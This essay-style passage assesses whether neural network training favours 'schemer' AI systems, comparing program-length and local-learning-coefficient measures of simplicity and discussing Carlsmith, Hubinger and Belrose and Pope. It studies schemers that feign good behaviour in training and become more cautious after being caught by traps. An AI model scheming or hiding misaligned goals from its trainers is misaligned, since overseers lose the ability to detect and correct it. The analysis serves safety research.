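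The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with this principle using Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are uniform on the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc. Similarly, a uniform prior on a weight and a uniform prior on its cube root give different distributions over functions.

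The addition example refutes arguments that count functions, but not those that count parameter settings. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings, so counting settings can predict that networks generalise. Another commenter calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value.

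The two arguments can still lead to different conclusions when we compare classes of goals. Suppose that a goal of C bits has prior weight 2^(−C), that one non-schemer goal takes 30 bits, and that 1,000 schemer goals take 40 bits each. The non-schemer goal is about a thousand times as likely as any single schemer goal. But together the schemer goals weigh 1,000 · 2^(−40), which is 98 per cent of the non-schemer goal's weight. Hubinger approximates each class by its simplest member, which here would understate the weight of the schemer class by a factor of 1,000.

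### Does relativity undermine the argument?

When complexity means λ, the claim that "a schemer's goal is simpler" is true or false only for a given architecture, prior and dataset. The earlier model that outputs w₁w₂² in training and w₁ − w₂ elsewhere shows how easily the answer can change. If a positive output elsewhere represents honest behaviour and a negative one represents scheming, the honest solutions have the lower local coefficient, 1/4 against 1/2. If the architecture computes w₁²w₂ in training instead, the coefficients swap and a Bayesian learner comes to favour scheming.

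For program length, the invariance theorem would make the choice of machine unimportant if the gap were large enough. Carlsmith says he is unsure when the theorem's constant matters to this argument. He estimates the gap at no more than about 50 bits, while an interpreter for an ordinary programming language can take millions of bits, so on that estimate the constant does matter.

In a toy example from Carlsmith, a network stores its concepts as numbered entries in a database, with the developers' goal at entry 12,634 and several goals that would motivate scheming among the first 100. Specifying the developers' goal takes about 13.6 bits, and specifying one of the others takes at most 6.6, which is at least 7 fewer. An instruction to swap the two entries has to specify both, which takes about 20 bits. This is larger than the difference between the two goals, so the theorem allows another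 machine to reverse their ranking.

The relativity of complexity removes a reason to believe that schemers are simpler, but it does not show that the belief is false in a particular network. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that almost any measure still makes friendly goals rare unless someone builds detailed information about friendliness into it. Suppose 99 goals in the database would motivate scheming, one would not, and the entries are in random order. The non-schemer goal then comes first only 1 per cent of the time.

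The post's author answers that this is a counting argument about counting arguments and has the same weakness. Engineers do not choose architectures at random, and training affects which concepts a network can use most easily. The author gives an example from biology: hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The example shows that selection can produce outcomes that make up a tiny share of the possibilities. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because legs help an animal survive, whereas a non-schemer may perform no better in training than a schemer.

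### Does it undermine the reassuring replies?

Belrose and Pope also argue that networks are biased against scheming. They describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to implement. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

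Both replies rely on a measure of complexity relative to an architecture. ReLU networks favour slowly changing functions, but networks with tanh or sine units and large weights need not. Whether a function changes slowly also depends on which inputs count as close together. Suppose a sign of deployment changes one input by 0.01 and the output moves from 1 to −1, an average slope of 200. If an early layer has already multiplied that change by 100 in recognising the situation, the later layers need a slope of only 2. The argument is about systems that understand their situation, and such systems probably have internal features of this kind.

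The essay's parody of the simplicity argument also depends on how simplicity is measured, and program length does not support it. The parody is that an overfitting network could compute something very simple outside the training set, such as a constant, so a bias towards simplicity should favour overfitting. But a program that adds correctly on 992 randomly chosen problems and prints a constant on all others has to identify those problems, which takes about 17,900 bits and makes it far longer, in any ordinary language, than a program that adds correctly everywhere. A schemer, unlike that program, doesn't need a list of its training examples, because it can use what it already knows about the world to judge whether it is in training.

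Speed might also count against scheming, since Carlsmith argues that schemers have to do extra reasoning, such as deciding to play along in training. Hubinger agrees that this makes them slower, but thinks that selecting for speed would make networks generalise badly. He cites translation models in which the smallest internal representation that fitted the training data gave the worst test loss. But size measures speed only indirectly, and the time a computation takes also depends on the machine. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can do reasoning that would be hard for it in a single pass.

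Some of the reassuring evidence does not depend on a complexity measure. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. Some of these bad networks lay close in parameter space to the one that ordinary training found, which had 98.5 per cent test accuracy. Ordinary training therefore avoids many solutions that fail on new data. But a schemer would also do well on new data, so this result does not favour non-schemers over schemers.

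Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference removes one reason to expect schemers, but it doesn't give a reason to expect none. Justifying such a low estimate also requires the claimed biases against scheming, which depend on the architecture as much as the bias towards scheming that Hubinger describes.

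### The network's own prior

A defender of the simplicity argument can replace program length with the network's own prior over functions. A training run's architecture and distribution of starting weights determine this prior, so nobody has to choose a programming language. Hubinger and Carlsmith both cite experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which gradient descent found functions with roughly the probabilities that random sampling would give. The argument then depends on what share of the parameter settings that fit the training data produce schemers.

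This also avoids a dispute about whether networks have separate goals at all. Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce a separate "goal slot", and regard goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour. If they are right, it makes little sense to add the complexity of a goal to that of a planning method. But we can still ask how much of the parameter space leads to scheming behaviour, even if no group of weights stores the goal.

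Defining simplicity by the network's prior makes the argument more relevant to actual training, but also takes away its intuitive support. If "simple" means that the prior gives something high probability, a Bayesian learner favours simplicity almost by definition. The argument then depends on the claim that schemers have more prior weight, and a short description in English or Python is no longer much evidence for that. The coding-theorem bound does not help, because it limits the probability of complex functions but does not guarantee that simple ones are likely. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is fairly vacuous, since anyone who knows the prior can give short codes to whatever it makes likely. He finds the experiments with small networks more informative.

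Measuring the prior by drawing random weights is feasible only for very small networks. If a system capable of scheming required just 1,000 bits of its weights to be right, the probability of drawing one at random would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. Researchers can instead sample around a trained network. They could deliberately train a schemer as a "model organism" and compare its local learning coefficient with that of an honest system. That comparison would omit the constant terms, which can decide the outcome. It would also cover only two regions of parameter space, while the probability of scheming depends on the total volume of all regions of each kind. The prior is measurable in principle, but no existing measurement supports either side.

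### Training data and careful schemers

Changing the training data can help when a system has learned the wrong goal but isn't scheming. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes corrected this, because going right then lost reward.

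Unlike this agent, a schemer behaves well on any input it believes is from training. If a schemer never makes a mistake in training, the loss term in the posterior odds that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use is zero for any n, which leaves only the difference in local coefficients. Ignoring constants, a schemer whose coefficient is lower by 1 would then be favoured by about a million to one after a million examples.

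Developers can try to create a difference in loss with traps, which are training situations that look like real opportunities to misbehave. Hubinger expects traps to catch some early schemers. But he thinks retraining a system that fails one would probably make it more cautious rather than honest, because a little extra caution is a smaller change than a new goal.

A calculation shows how this could happen in a Bayesian learner. Suppose one example in 10,000 is a trap. A careless schemer misbehaves in half of the traps, adding 10 units of loss each time, while a cautious schemer never does. Suppose also that, compared with the careless schemer's coefficient, the cautious schemer's is 1 higher and the non-schemer's is 10 higher. The table gives each system's total penalty minus the careless schemer's complexity term.

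| Examples | Careless schemer | Cautious schemer | Non-schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 5 | 9.2 | 92 |
| 10⁶ | 500 | 13.8 | 138 |

With a million examples, the traps make the careless schemer far less likely than the non-schemer, but the cautious schemer is more likely than either. If the non-schemer had a lower coefficient than the cautious schemer, it would be the most likely of the three with the same traps. Traps therefore make careless schemers less likely in both cases, but whether the learner favors a cautious schemer or a non-schemer depends on coefficients that nobody has measured.

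Data may help even if they include no inputs on which the two systems differ. In Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets, adding strings on which two rules agreed changed which rule the networks learned. In principle, developers could find ordinary examples that make scheming harder to represent, even if the schemer handles all of them correctly. But Wang and Murfet could test the result on strings where the rules disagreed, and developers may have no equivalent test for a cautious schemer.

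The timing of the data may matter too. Carlsmith points out that before a system understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide a goal that conflicts with its task. During this period, training penalises the goal whenever acting on it loses reward, so he suggests concentrating adversarial training there. A Bayesian posterior does not depend on the order in which a fixed set of examples arrives, so neither λ nor Kolmogorov complexity can represent the advantage of early adversarial training.

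### Conclusions that hold under either measure

Under both measures, a performance penalty on every example eventually outweighs any advantage in simplicity, because the total penalty grows like n, while the advantage is a fixed number of bits for program length and grows only like log n for λ. The table shows how small a penalty per example would cancel an advantage of 50 bits, the limit in Carlsmith's estimate, or a difference of 25 in λ, which is what 50 parameters contribute if each adds 1/2.

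| Examples | Extra loss per example that cancels 50 bits | Extra loss per example that cancels 25 in λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.000035 | 0.00035 |
| 10⁹ | 0.000000035 | 0.00000052 |

This supports Carlsmith's guess that the disadvantages of a schemer's extra reasoning outweigh the advantages of its simpler goal, provided that the reasoning reduces performance. He acknowledges that the reduction could be too small to matter among everything else that affects training. A network with spare capacity might do the reasoning without losing any performance.

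The difference could also favour the schemer. Hubinger argues that a schemer uses everything it knows about what its trainers want, whereas a system with a slightly wrong built-in goal or pointer makes mistakes in training. If those mistakes hurt training performance more than the schemer's reasoning does, the same calculation makes the schemer more likely. We can't determine which effect is larger from either complexity measure.

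If schemers and non-schemers perform equally well, more data of the same kind won't correct a preference for schemers. With a prior based on program length, more data doesn't change the odds between two systems that make identical predictions in training. If their local learning coefficients differ, more data shifts the odds further towards the system with the lower coefficient. In both cases, good behaviour in training is no evidence against a schemer that would have behaved identically.

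Neither measure therefore yields a probability of 25 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Refuting the simplicity argument would change Carlsmith's estimate only slightly, because he relies mainly on the hazy counting argument. That argument assumes that we are uncertain about which goals training favours, and the dependence of complexity on architecture and data is one more reason to be uncertain.
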